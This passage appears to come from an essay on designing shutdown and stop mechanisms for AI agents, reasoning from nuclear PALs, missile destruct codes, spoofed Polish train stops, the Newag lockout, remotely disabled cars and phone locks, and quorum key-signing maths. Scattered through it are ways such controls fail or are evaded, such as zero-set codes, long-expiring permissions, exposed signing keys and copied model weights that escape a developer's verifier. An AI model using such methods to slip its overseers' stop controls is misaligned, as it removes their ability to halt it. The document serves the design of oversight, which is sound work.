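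The SAC history is the best evidence, because SAC's historians wrote it decades before the argument began. The passage Blair quotes doesn't mention zeros, but it shows that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The evidence for the zeros is the manual and Blair's memory. A "normal" setting could imply a different one in wartime, but that seems unlikely if the checklist never told anybody to change it. Perhaps the denial is literally true because the military didn't count eight zeros as a code, but that would hardly be reassuring.

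SAC's choice of zeros removed one barrier to launch, but one person still couldn't start a war. HuffPost, citing the National Museum of the US Air Force, reports that a launch also required officers to turn keys simultaneously and check launch orders against codes from a safe. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles today, compares enabling a Minuteman to cocking a gun, after which the crew must still vote to launch.

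In a June 2004 message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin argued that Blair had confused two devices. A PAL sits inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier, while the Minuteman lock was part of a "use control system" that governed the missile. PALs were for weapons that an enemy or an ally might seize, and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Bellovin wasn't particularly surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared that locks would fail in a war.

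Bellovin is right about the devices, and Kennedy's memorandum covers only weapons in NATO commands, but somebody did want to protect Minuteman against its own operators. The Fletcher Committee studied Minuteman in 1961, and its papers appeared in redacted form in 2016. Its document list includes a directive to Boeing about "unauthorized launch protection" and a study of safeguards against inadvertent launch. If SAC then set the locks to zeros, it defeated a safeguard that others had asked for.

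### Why users defeat a lock

SAC could get around the locks just by choosing their setting, without breaking them or refusing to install them. An inspector who asked whether the missiles had locks would have been told, truthfully, that they did, and McNamara still believed in them some forty years later. The inspector would also have needed to ask where the code was kept and what happened when someone entered a wrong one.

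An AI company that fears outages could similarly undermine a system that looks sound in a diagram. It could give each agent a permission that expires, but only after ten years. Or it could require a signed stop command but leave the private key in a folder that every employee can open.

According to Blair's 2015 account, SAC changed its mind in 1977 because it wanted fewer missile crews to save money. The remaining crews would work more shifts, so SAC wanted to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake, which meant relaxing the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons. A working lock compensated for the reduced supervision. In 2004 Blair had given a different impression, mentioning that in 1977 he had co-written an article on terrorism and urged SAC to activate the locks. Bellovin's message also credits that article. The SAC history supports the explanation about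 crews, and new panels for the whole force were presumably in preparation before the article came out.

The military may have accepted locks because they let generals in Europe move their weapons forward and let SAC run its missiles with fewer people. A company might likewise take better care of a shutdown trigger if having one allowed it to leave agents running overnight unattended.

Even a code that has stayed secret needs changing from time to time. In *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change* (2024), Noffsinger reports that Twentieth Air Force, which operates the Minuteman force, had just changed codes remotely across all its units for the first time. Missile crews sent the new codes from their launch centres, so maintenance teams didn't have to install them by hand. The Air Force took about six decades to achieve this, which suggests that replacing keys on millions of chips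 could be difficult.

### No recall after launch

A PAL cannot stop a missile after launch. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, write that nobody can recall or deactivate an American nuclear missile in flight, and that this was a deliberate choice.

They quote Schlosser on how it came about. Test missiles usually carried explosives that ground staff could set off by radio if a missile strayed. SAC refused to put the same device on operational missiles, in case the Soviets found a way to "detonate them all in midflight." Thomas Power, who commanded SAC from 1957 to 1964, objected that any means of calling a missile back or blowing it up would give "knowledge agents" (apparently people who had learned the secret) a way to turn it into a dud.

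In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any weapon they launched by accident. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that the US government had never deployed any means of doing so. The physicist searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and found no official study of postlaunch destruction. Allen and Levin report that there was still no device for it in 2024, and they want one in Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman.

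Test ranges have long used remote destruction. Frankel mentions a range safety officer who destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters after the explosion, and another who came within seconds of destroying a Trident II missile on its third test. These cases show that a destruct command can work, but not that it would be safe from an enemy. Frankel doesn't describe how the receiver on a test vehicle checks that a command is genuine. A range is also much easier to protect than a missile force at war, because staff know when each vehicle will fly and a false command would waste a test flight rather than disarm a country.

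Authentication would matter less if nobody had to send a command. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes a Navy plan to fit test missiles with an onboard system that destroys them if they go off course. A forged radio command can't set off a system that takes no radio commands, although a faulty sensor could. But this approach works only for conditions a missile's instruments can measure, such as being off course, and not for whether the president ordered the launch.

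### How Frankel would destroy a missile in flight

Frankel proposed a "destructive action link", by analogy with a PAL. It would work as follows:

1. Satellites or sensors near the silo detect the launch and alert a control centre.
2. The people entitled to order a launch decide whether anyone ordered this one.
3. If nobody did, the centre sends a destruct code to the missile through a satellite.
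4. The missile compares the code with the number stored inside it and destroys itself if they match.
5. The centre tells the target country where the missile is, so that its sensors can confirm the destruction.

The last step rules out the simplest design, a signal that quietly disarms the warhead. Disarming it would prevent the explosion, but the target country would still see a missile coming and might fire back before it landed.

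Frankel calculated that a satellite would need only about 12 watts to signal a missile, and the inputs to that calculation give the same figure. Time is a tighter limit than power. By Allen and Levin's figures, a missile launched from the United States takes about thirty minutes to reach Russia, and one launched from a submarine takes about half as long. Hot gas around the warhead also blocks radio near the end of the flight. Somebody therefore has to detect the launch, establish that it was unauthorised and send the code within perhaps twenty-five minutes, or ten for a submarine's missile.

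The code would be a random 32-bit number, which has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values. Frankel would let the missile accept only a limited number of tries. With 100 tries, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing the code. With 100 tries at each of 1,000 missiles with separate codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 43,000.

Frankel would also change the codes regularly, which means sending new ones from the missile to the control centre. Both ends hold the same random key. The missile's equipment compares each bit of the new code with the key, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the message is 010011. The centre compares the message with its key in the same way and recovers 011010. As long as nobody uses the key twice, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the code, because every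 possible code fits the message equally well.

This keeps the code secret but doesn't authenticate the message. If somebody altered one bit in transit, the centre would store the wrong code, and a real destruct command would later fail. A working system would also need to check who sent the new code.

### Could an enemy use the destruct code?

Frankel deals well with guessing and eavesdropping, the easy parts of SAC's objection. Jamming hardly matters, because an enemy under attack would want the destruct command to get through. Allen and Levin add that engineers can secure a radio link far better now than when SAC made its decision, and they argue that officials have grossly underestimated the available protections.

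But Power was worried about people who knew the secret, and a stronger cipher doesn't stop a spy from copying a code out of a safe. SAC could also lose a thousand missiles to a stolen list of codes, whereas it loses only one to a broken engine.

Frankel suggests two defences against theft of the codes. The first is to distribute them among several centres. If ten centres each hold the codes for 100 missiles, a spy in one of them can threaten only a tenth of the force. The second is to split each code between centres, so that no single centre can use it. As with any quorum, this also makes legitimate use harder, and the missile may be only minutes from its target.

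The other answer is a second code, the disable code, which would turn off the missile's destruct mechanism for the rest of the flight. The control centre would send it after a deliberate launch, and any destruct codes the enemy had stolen would no longer work. Nobody could turn the mechanism back on remotely. Frankel included the disable code because, as the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy had remarked, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

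The disable code answers SAC's objection only for a launch that the president has ordered and will never regret. If the president might regret the launch, the country has to give up either the ability to recall the missiles or the guarantee against stolen codes. Suppose radar wrongly reports an attack and the president orders missiles launched in reply, which is perhaps the case that most needs a recall. If the control centre has sent the disable code, it can't recall the missiles when the mistake comes to light. If it has waited, as Frankel advises for launches made on warning, an enemy with stolen codes can destroy the missiles. Allen and Levin cite a near miss from a false warning in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a satellite report of American missiles to be wrong.

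The disable code is also a new target. A rogue officer who launched a missile and had the disable code could make the launch irreversible. For this reason, Frankel would keep disable codes high in the chain of command, even if lower levels held the launch codes. But then the disable code has to travel further during a nuclear war, when communications are likely to be at their worst, and anyone with a stolen destruct code could still destroy the missiles it doesn't reach.

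Recall might also make leaders less careful. Frankel thought it would give them about twenty more minutes to find out whether an attack was real, but he acknowledged that a president might launch missiles to frighten an opponent, expecting to destroy them later. He considered this unrealistic, but if a president did try it, a single lost signal would be enough to start a war.

Retired submarine commanders gave Frankel the more practical objection that the device would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. But they slightly preferred it to PALs, which would prevent a launch instead of undoing it. Frankel thinks this is because destroying a missile after launch doesn't interfere with the commander's own decision to fire. In 1990 the Navy's nuclear weapons at sea still had no PALs.

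Frankel overstates the case in finding no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject recall on national security grounds. The design makes theft difficult and limits the damage, but any missile that can still be recalled remains at risk. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely a mistaken launch is compared with a successful theft, and nobody has published good estimates of either. Frankel argues that the two superpowers had spent almost nothing on the danger of an unauthorised launch compared with what they spent on making authorised ones work, so the case for at least studying recall looks strong. Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that former senator Sam Nunn took up a similar idea that year, proposing that the United States, Russia and other countries all install self-destruct devices as a cheaper protection than missile defence.

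### Tanks that need a renewal code

In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including tanks and helicopters. It then used some of it to take the Mosul Dam. In response, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed a safeguard in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. A tank or missile launcher would have an expiry date, after which it would work only if it received a digitally signed renewal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive routinely unless somebody had stolen the weapon.

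This is the same arrangement as a chip licence, and the length of the permission matters just as much. If a tank's permission had a year left when ISIS captured it, the time limit would not have prevented the attack on the dam. Daily renewal would have made the tank useless to ISIS by the next morning, but an enemy could also have stopped the Iraqi army's tanks by jamming the satellite signal for a day.

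Zittrain considered several possible holders of the switch. The army that bought the weapons could hold it, which is the simplest choice and the one buyers would mind least. The supplying government could keep it, but many buyers would then go elsewhere. The UN Security Council could also hold it and disable weapons only after a vote, which Zittrain expected Russia or China to veto in most cases. A single veto would then keep the weapons running. If the weapons instead stopped working unless the Council voted to renew them, a single veto would disable them.

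Zittrain's own doubts begin with the always/never demand, since the switch might not work when needed, or an enemy might hack it and use it. Tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle, and armies have accepted the risk that somebody else will drive the tank away. Zittrain thought modern cryptography could do better than an ignition key from 1949.

Another of Zittrain's doubts would apply even if the cryptography were perfect. Governments that trusted the switch might export more weapons, and if somebody then found an easy way around it, the world would be worse off than if the switch had never existed. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by releasing a more dangerous system because it has a shutdown trigger. The trigger would then have to protect against the added danger as well as the original one.

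### Where AI differs from a warhead

Permissive action links (PALs) mostly guard against unauthorised starting. A warhead sits idle for decades, so losing its code does no immediate harm on a day when nobody needs the weapon. An AI agent that answers a hospital's phones is in constant use, and the hospital would notice within minutes if the agent lost its permission to run. Staying locked until a code arrives, as a PAL does, would therefore be much more disruptive for AI than for a warhead.

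Frankel's destruct code is a closer match for an AI stop command, because it acts on something already in motion. SAC's objection to it also applies to an agent that guards a network, but only weakly to a shop's pricing agent. Few people would go to much trouble to stop the pricing agent, and the shop can restart it after a false alarm, whereas a destroyed missile can't be recovered. The shop can therefore use a trigger that is easier to activate than the military would accept for a missile.

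Where a lock sits also affects whether a thief has to bypass it. A permissive action link (PAL) is buried inside the warhead, so anyone who steals the warhead takes the lock too. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end." By contrast, a thief who copies a model's weights can leave the verifier behind on the developer's server and never has to bypass it.

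Unlike an AI model, a warhead also can't be copied. Each of Frankel's codes would belong to one missile, and destroying that missile would end the threat from it. If a thief runs a stolen model on a hundred machines, all hundred copies will keep running even if the developer stops its own copy and revokes every key it has issued.

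## Lessons from remotely disabled trains, vehicles and phones

Armed forces almost never use their nuclear codes, so there is little record of how the codes fail in practice. Railways, car dealers and phone makers have used remote stops daily for years, and when one goes wrong, passengers and drivers complain, the police investigate and newspapers report it.

### Who can stop a Polish train?

Poland's railways have an emergency signal, known as radio-stop, meant to let people who see danger on the line bring trains to a halt. The equipment on the train checks only that it has received the right signal, not who sent it, so a stranger who can reproduce the signal can also stop trains. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a halt triggered by the content of a message, regardless of who sent it.

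Over one weekend in late August 2023, outsiders sent false emergency signals that stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions of Poland, according to officials cited in Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Near Szczecin, someone followed the signal with the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023). TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that false signals halted 25 passenger trains in four regions the following Tuesday.

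The stop signal gave no evidence of who had sent it, and the anthem was only weak evidence of Russian involvement because anyone could have played it. That Sunday, police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok over misuse of the signal. One was a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) reports that some analysts objected to calling this a cyber-attack because the culprits had used the railway's own radio channels. The objection was reasonable, since nobody needed to break into a computer or steal a key, and the trains behaved as designed.

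The arrests didn't end the misuse. Seven months later, someone began stopping trains on the bridges of Wrocław, according to *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, an announcement by Poland's internal security agency (ABW). On 3 April, apparently in 2025, officers caught a 57-year-old man trying to stop another train, more than a year after he had started. Finding him took several months and the combined work of the agency, military counterintelligence, the cybercrime police, the railway guards and the communications regulator. All that effort removed only one sender, and anyone else could still use the system.

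Officials disagree about how dangerous a false stop is. PKP PLK, which runs the tracks, said the 2023 stoppages put no passengers at risk, and that radio-stop isn't part of the system that controls rail traffic. The security agency said the man in Wrocław had risked a large-scale disaster. The railway wants to reassure passengers and the agency wants to justify an arrest, so both may be exaggerating. A train halted on open track is probably safe if the ordinary signals still keep other trains away from it, but hard braking can injure passengers, and a bridge is a bad place to evacuate them from.

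### Why leave a stop signal open?

The argument for an open signal is that anyone who sees danger should be able to stop the train. Suppose a track worker sees a lorry stuck on a level crossing, and a train is two kilometres away, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour. If the train needs one kilometre to stop, she has 30 seconds to act. If she must first enter a code, or her radio's key expired last week, the train may well hit the lorry.

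The costs also favour stopping. Suppose a needless stop costs $10,000 in delays and ignoring a genuine warning costs $10 million. By the earlier formula for doubtful stop requests, the train should stop if the chance that the signal is genuine is above 10,000 / 10,010,000, or about 0.1%. On these invented figures, a weekend with 100 false stops would cost $1 million, and preventing one collision would save ten times that.

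But that calculation treats false alarms as accidents. An attacker can trigger one at the worst moment, such as when a train is carrying military supplies or, similarly, when an AI agent is in the middle of a critical task. If false alarms are frequent, staff may also get into the habit of restarting trains before checking the line.

Anyone can also pull the emergency handle in a passenger carriage, but this causes far less trouble because the person has to be on the train, other passengers can see who did it, and only that train stops. Radio-stop lets someone stop several trains at once from a distance and then leave.

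A railway could let all of its staff send the signal and still shut out strangers by putting a cryptographic key in every railway radio. Track workers would press the same button as before, and the radio would use its key to authenticate the signal. An attacker could still steal a radio, but that is harder than imitating an unauthenticated signal. The changeover would be difficult because, until every radio has a key, trains must either accept the old signal, which strangers can imitate, or ignore it, which leaves staff with old radios without a working signal.

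A stop that anyone can trigger could also suit some AI systems. If a warehouse robot is about to drive into a shelf, any bystander should be able to stop it. A red button on its back gives that power only to people in the room. The argument is much weaker for an agent that runs on a server, because a stranger on the internet rarely knows enough to see an accident coming.

### Brake commands with weak authentication

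American freight trains carry a device on the last car that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes. In July 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) that this radio link has weak authentication. An attacker could therefore send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA rates the attack as low in complexity and scores its severity at 7.2 out of 10. The advisory doesn't describe an actual attack.

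The device at a train's rear doesn't need to accept commands from just anyone. A track worker may need to stop a train she isn't on, but normally only the train's own locomotive has any reason to send commands to this device. Checking the sender would therefore lock out hardly anyone who might need to brake in an emergency. Because the weakness could also make the brakes fail, it could cause both a wrongful stop and a failure to stop.

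The industry had known about the problem for 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025). Manufacturers' reliance on a shared protocol helps explain the delay, if not excuse it. Siemens, which makes some of the affected devices, says that the fault is in the protocol, that it can't offer countermeasures for its own products, and that no software fix is planned. If one company required signatures, its devices would reject commands from every locomotive that couldn't sign them.

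The remedy is therefore to replace the system, and the Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025). Two decades of inaction suggest that companies building AI agents to work with one another's software should agree on how to authenticate a stop command before they have millions of agents running. Adding authentication later would require everyone to change at about the same time.

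### Trains that stopped in the repair shop

In the Newag case, there may have been no stop message. Newag is a Polish manufacturer whose Impuls trains run on several regional railways. In 2022, the railway in Lower Silesia sent some of them for maintenance to an independent company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of to Newag.

RAILTARGET reports that two trains then sat in the workshop and wouldn't run. SPS tried to tow one of them out of the way with a working Impuls, but that train also stopped once the two were coupled. Another Impuls then failed in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its Impuls trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day.

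Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but RAILTARGET reports that 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, to examine the software. They announced that they had found undocumented code that locked the trains under conditions matching a stay in an independent workshop. The trains eventually ran again. Railway Technology puts the number of trains in dispute at 11.

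In its own chronology of the affair, Newag (2025) says it can't be held responsible for faults caused by unauthorised interference with its control systems, and that this interference endangers passengers. It also accuses the hackers of telling the public how to break into controllers that other manufacturers use too.

That last complaint has some merit, because anyone who can unlock a train's controller might also be able to lock it. But according to RAILTARGET, SPS hired the hackers because the trains had already stopped, which is evidence against interference as the cause of the original failures. Ordinary repair work might conceivably have caused them, but Newag's remark about a safety system suggests that the software blocked the trains by design, whatever the purpose.

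No court appears to have published a judgment in the dispute as of early December 2026. Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million for damage to its reputation. SPS was then preparing a counterclaim for an apology and the cost of the idle trains. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had also taken up the case.

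If the researchers are right, authentication would not have helped the railway, because the trigger was a rule already written into the software and nobody had to forge or steal anything to activate it. This would be a case of abuse as well as lockout, since the manufacturer would have used its legitimate access to the software against its own customers. The railway needed a full list of the conditions that could stop its trains and a way to restart them without asking the manufacturer. Anyone who buys an AI system with a built-in shutdown trigger needs the same two things, and should get them in writing before the system goes into service.

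### One password and a hundred cars

In early 2010, drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop. They had all bought their cars from Texas Auto Center, which sold to people who couldn't otherwise get credit, on the condition that it could fit a device under the dashboard, according to ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. If a buyer fell behind on payments, the dealership could use a website to block the starter, or to sound the horn to help its agents find a car that the owner had hidden.

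Police said a 20-year-old whom the dealership had fired used this website to disable more than 100 cars. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that they charged him with felony breach of computer security. The coverage doesn't report a verdict, so this remains an accusation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* notes that the dealership had closed his account when he left. He allegedly logged in with another employee's password, which the website accepted.

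Strictly speaking, this was spoofing, since the man had been fired and had no authority left to abuse, but the case is still good evidence about abuse. The service received a valid login followed by valid commands, just as it would have from a malicious employee. If he had acted the day before he lost his job, he could have used his own account, and no password check would have stopped him.

The dealership was slow to see what was happening. In mid-February, staff noticed odd changes in their records, including a 2009 car listed under the name of the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. Customers then began to call, and the dealership assumed their cars had mechanical faults. Staff also found that someone had ordered $130,000 of parts and equipment from the company that made the devices. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for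 car immobilisation hack* (2010). The police later traced the activity to the man's computer.

The drivers had to call tow trucks, or disconnect their batteries to silence the horns. Some missed work and lost pay. A controller at the dealership told Carlton that the man probably "thought what he was doing was a harmless prank."

Limiting how many cars each account could disable would have helped more than a stronger password. A dealership rarely needs to disable a hundred cars in a month. If each account could disable only five a day without a second person's approval, disabling 100 would have taken 20 days, and customers would have started calling to complain on the first day. A text message telling the driver why the car was disabled and what number to call would have exposed the fraud even sooner. It would also protect drivers if the dealership itself disabled the car of somebody who had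 paid on time.

Nvidia's security chief objected to chip kill switches by comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake. A dealer in Austin did have this kind of control, and its customers had agreed to it. But their consent was fairly weak, because they agreed out of need for a car and couldn't get credit elsewhere. An AI vendor with many customers who can't easily leave could obtain the same weak consent through its terms of service.

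### Stolen tractors in Ukraine

In spring 2022, press reports described how Russian troops had taken tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Some of the machines ended up in Chechnya, where they wouldn't start because somebody had locked them remotely. The stories were popular, and few readers worried about who had sent the command or what checks the machines had run before acting on it.

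The approval makes sense. The dealer owned the machines, the people who lost the use of them were thieves, and a combine harvester that doesn't start hurts nobody. Whoever shut down the Mozi botnet probably met with similar approval. But the lock would have worked equally well on a farmer who had paid for his tractor and was arguing with the manufacturer over a repair, so farmers have to rely on the judgment of whoever controls it.

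Popular uses of a remote switch are poor evidence that it is safe. The tractors stolen from Melitopol showed that remote locking can work across a border, against an opponent with time and a motive to defeat it. They didn't show what would stop a manufacturer from misusing the lock, because whoever controlled it and the rightful owner both wanted the tractors locked. The Newag trains are a fairer test because the two sides disagreed.

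### Did phone locks reduce theft?

With a phone lock, the person who owns and uses the device also has the password that unlocks it. Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone in September 2013. If a thief erases a locked phone to sell it, the phone won't work again until someone enters the owner's account password.

The lock is more like an expiring permission than a stop command. The phone needs permission before it can start afresh, so a thief can't defeat the lock just by keeping the phone offline. But the owner doesn't need renewals for everyday use, which avoids the main drawback of expiring permissions, that a network failure can disable a phone that is already working.

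In the 12 months after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015). Crime can fall for many reasons, so it is more useful to compare iPhones with Samsung phones, which had no such lock until April 2014. Claims Journal (2014) gives police figures for both brands. The New York figures compare the first five months of 2014 with the same months of 2013, and those for two other cities compare the six months before and after Apple's lock.

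| City | Apple | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Robberies down 19%, grand larcenies down 29% | Robberies and grand larcenies up more than 40% |
| San Francisco | Robberies down 38% | Robberies up 12% |
| London | Thefts down 24% | Thefts up 3% |

If better policing or a stronger economy had caused the fall in iPhone thefts, thefts of Samsung phones should have fallen too. Their rise is good evidence that the lock mattered. It also suggests that some thieves switched brands, so some of the thefts that iPhone owners avoided happened to people with other phones instead. Suppose thieves in San Francisco had been taking 800 iPhones and 200 Samsung phones. The changes in the table would mean 304 fewer stolen iPhones and 24 more stolen Samsungs, so total thefts would fall by 28%, compared with 38% for iPhones alone. Samsung phones may also have been getting more popular, in which case fewer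 thieves switched than the figures suggest.

iPhone thefts fell by only 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and rose by 32% in Seattle, according to 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, who had campaigned for kill switches, suggested that thieves still stole iPhones because older ones weren't locked by default and buyers might want a disabled phone for its parts. A thief usually can't tell whether a phone is locked before stealing it, so every owner is less protected when only some turn on the lock.

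Lawmakers disagreed over that default. Minnesota's 2014 law and a federal bill only required phone makers to make a lock available, while California's bill required it to be on by default, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*. California's law took effect in 2015. Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell by 22% from 2015 to 2016, to 50% below their 2013 level, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017). The station interviewed people who had never heard of the law. The lock could protect them anyway, which is a good argument for turning it on by default.

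National figures are harder to interpret. FindLaw cites a Consumer Reports estimate that a million fewer Americans had a phone stolen in 2014 than in 2013, a drop of more than 30%. It also notes that Android phones were slower to adopt kill switches, so the switches probably don't account for the whole drop.

### Keeping the lock working

A lock that defeats thieves one year may not do so ten years later. Criminals developed software that could reset stolen iPhones despite the lock, so the phones could be sold abroad as new. By 2026 London's police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, was pressing phone companies to stop this and had set them a deadline of 1 June, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met officers target phone thieves in Friday night operation*. The force then announced an agreement with Apple in *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. 9to5Mac reports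 that Apple used data from the partnership to block the reset software, and that the vast majority of phones stolen in London in recent weeks had not been reset.

Thieves took 14,000 fewer phones in London between June 2025 and May 2026 than in the year before, a fall of 18%, according to TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference*. They still stole roughly 64,000, more than a decade after the lock was introduced. Apple's fix may turn out to work very well, but the 18% fall isn't evidence that it does. Most of the fall came before the fix, and the police were using drones, fast e-bikes and facial recognition against thieves in the same period. The police announcement also includes a 13.9% fall in vehicle crime, which a phone lock could not have caused.

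Apple's first phone lock worked for a while and then needed repair, which Apple could do because it still controls the phones' software. American railways, by contrast, need new equipment to fix their brake commands. The makers of an AI shutdown trigger should be able to update it, although attackers could also use any update channel.

### What the locks cost owners

Police forces count stolen phones, but figures on how many rightful owners are locked out of their phones are hard to find. The lock's benefits are therefore much better documented than its harms, and anyone who claims it does more good than harm is partly assuming that few rightful owners are locked out.

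A phone's account lock can block legitimate users as well as thieves. An owner who forgets the account password sees the same screen as a thief. Someone who buys a used phone may discover that the seller never removed the lock and no longer answers messages. A family may be unable to use a dead relative's phone. A robber can also force an owner to reveal the password, and the lock will accept it, just as a verifier would accept a stop command signed under threat.

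Most of these harms are smaller when a shutdown can be reversed. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the laws in Minnesota and Congress prescribe a "soft" kill switch, which the rightful owner can undo. Campaigners for tougher measures wanted a "hard" one. A hard switch would make a stolen phone worthless even to a thief with the password, but an owner whose phone was disabled by mistake would have to buy a new one. For an AI system that somebody can restart in a minute, a soft stop is clearly the better choice, provided that restarting it requires at least as much proof of authority as stopping it did. Otherwise, whoever was running the system improperly will turn it back on.

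The table sets out each case by the risk it illustrates and the safeguard that would have helped most.

| Case | Risk | What the system checked before stopping | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish radio-stop | Spoofing | That the signal was the right one | A key in each railway radio |
| End-of-train devices | Spoofing | The message, with weak authentication of its sender | Proof that a brake command came from the train's own locomotive |
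| Newag trains | Lockout, and abuse if the researchers are right | Conditions written into the software, according to the researchers | A full list of stop conditions and a restart the owner controls |
| Texas cars | Abuse, by way of a former colleague's password | The password | A limit on how many cars one account can disable, and notice to drivers |
| Ukrainian tractors | Possible abuse in other hands | Not publicly established | Rules on when a dealer or manufacturer may lock a machine |
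| Phone activation locks | Lockout | The owner's account password | A dependable way to prove ownership without the password |

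## Deciding who holds the keys

One stolen password was enough to disable a hundred cars in Texas because the dealership's website required only one person's approval. Requiring a quorum of keyholders would force a thief to steal several keys, but the rightful holders also couldn't shut a system down until several of them responded, perhaps at 3 a.m.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose a company has only one key that can stop its agent. There is a 2% chance that the key is stolen, which would let a thief stop the agent, and a 10% chance that the key is unavailable when the company needs it, which would make a rightful stop fail. The holder might be on a plane, or might have left the key in a locked office.

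The company then gives keys to five people and requires signatures from any three. If each key's risk of theft is independent of the others, the chance that a thief gets one particular set of three keys and no others is 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.00077%. There are ten possible sets of three, so the chance of losing exactly three keys is about 0.0077%. The chance of losing four or five adds almost nothing, so the total chance that a thief gets at least three keys is about 0.008%.

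A rightful stop fails if at least three keys are unavailable. The chance that exactly three are unavailable is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. The chance is 0.045% for exactly four and 0.001% for all five, which brings the total to about 0.9%. Requiring three of five keys is therefore better than relying on a single key on both counts.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance a thief can send a stop | Chance a rightful stop fails |
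|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Two | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.00008% | 8% |
| Five | 0.0000003% | 41% |

If there are five keys and each is independently available 90% of the time, all five are available only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring all five would therefore make a legitimate shutdown fail 41% of the time, though the risk of a thief triggering one would be negligible. Letting any one holder act alone nearly guarantees that a legitimate shutdown succeeds, but a thief then needs to steal only one of the five keys.

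Whether to require two or three signatures depends on which error does more harm. If a forged stop and a failed stop are equally bad, two is better, because the risks of the two errors add up to 0.43%, compared with 0.86% for three. If a forged stop is ten times as bad, as it might be for an agent that guards a network, three is clearly better.

The number of signatures required also determines how many holders it takes to block a stop. If three of five must sign, any three can block it by refusing, and if all five must sign, any one can. If the system instead runs on permission that expires unless the holders renew it, the same refusals halt the system.

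A quorum also takes time. The engineer's stop command for the pricing agent expired after five minutes, which is plenty for one person at a laptop, but three people would have to read and sign the same command in that time. If the company allowed an hour instead, anyone who intercepted the command could hold it for up to an hour before delivering it.

### When keys fail together

Failures of real keys are correlated. If a company buys five identical signing devices, all five have the same flaws. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that one flaw exposes every key. The chance that a thief can forge a stop under the three-of-five rule then rises roughly 65-fold, from 0.008% to about 0.51%. Requiring all five signatures would hardly reduce that chance.

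The same happens with availability. If there is a 2% chance that a network failure cuts off all five holders at once, a rightful stop fails about 2.8% of the time instead of 0.9%. An attacker can also choose a time when all the key holders are away, such as a holiday weekend. A fire that makes a stop necessary may also force the key holders out of the building.

Spreading the keys across different cities and types of device helps protect against accidents and theft, but it does little to prevent abuse if all five holders work for the same person. A chief executive who wants to halt a customer's agents can pressure five employees almost as easily as one. To protect against that, at least some of the keys have to go to people the chief executive can't fire.

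### Who could hold a key?

The developer is the obvious candidate to hold the shutdown key. It can see how its model behaves for many customers, and it can withdraw a faulty version from all of them. But it would lose a day's revenue and be embarrassed if it halted its main product, so it may wait for more evidence than the public would like. It could also use the key against a customer, as the train maker Newag allegedly did.

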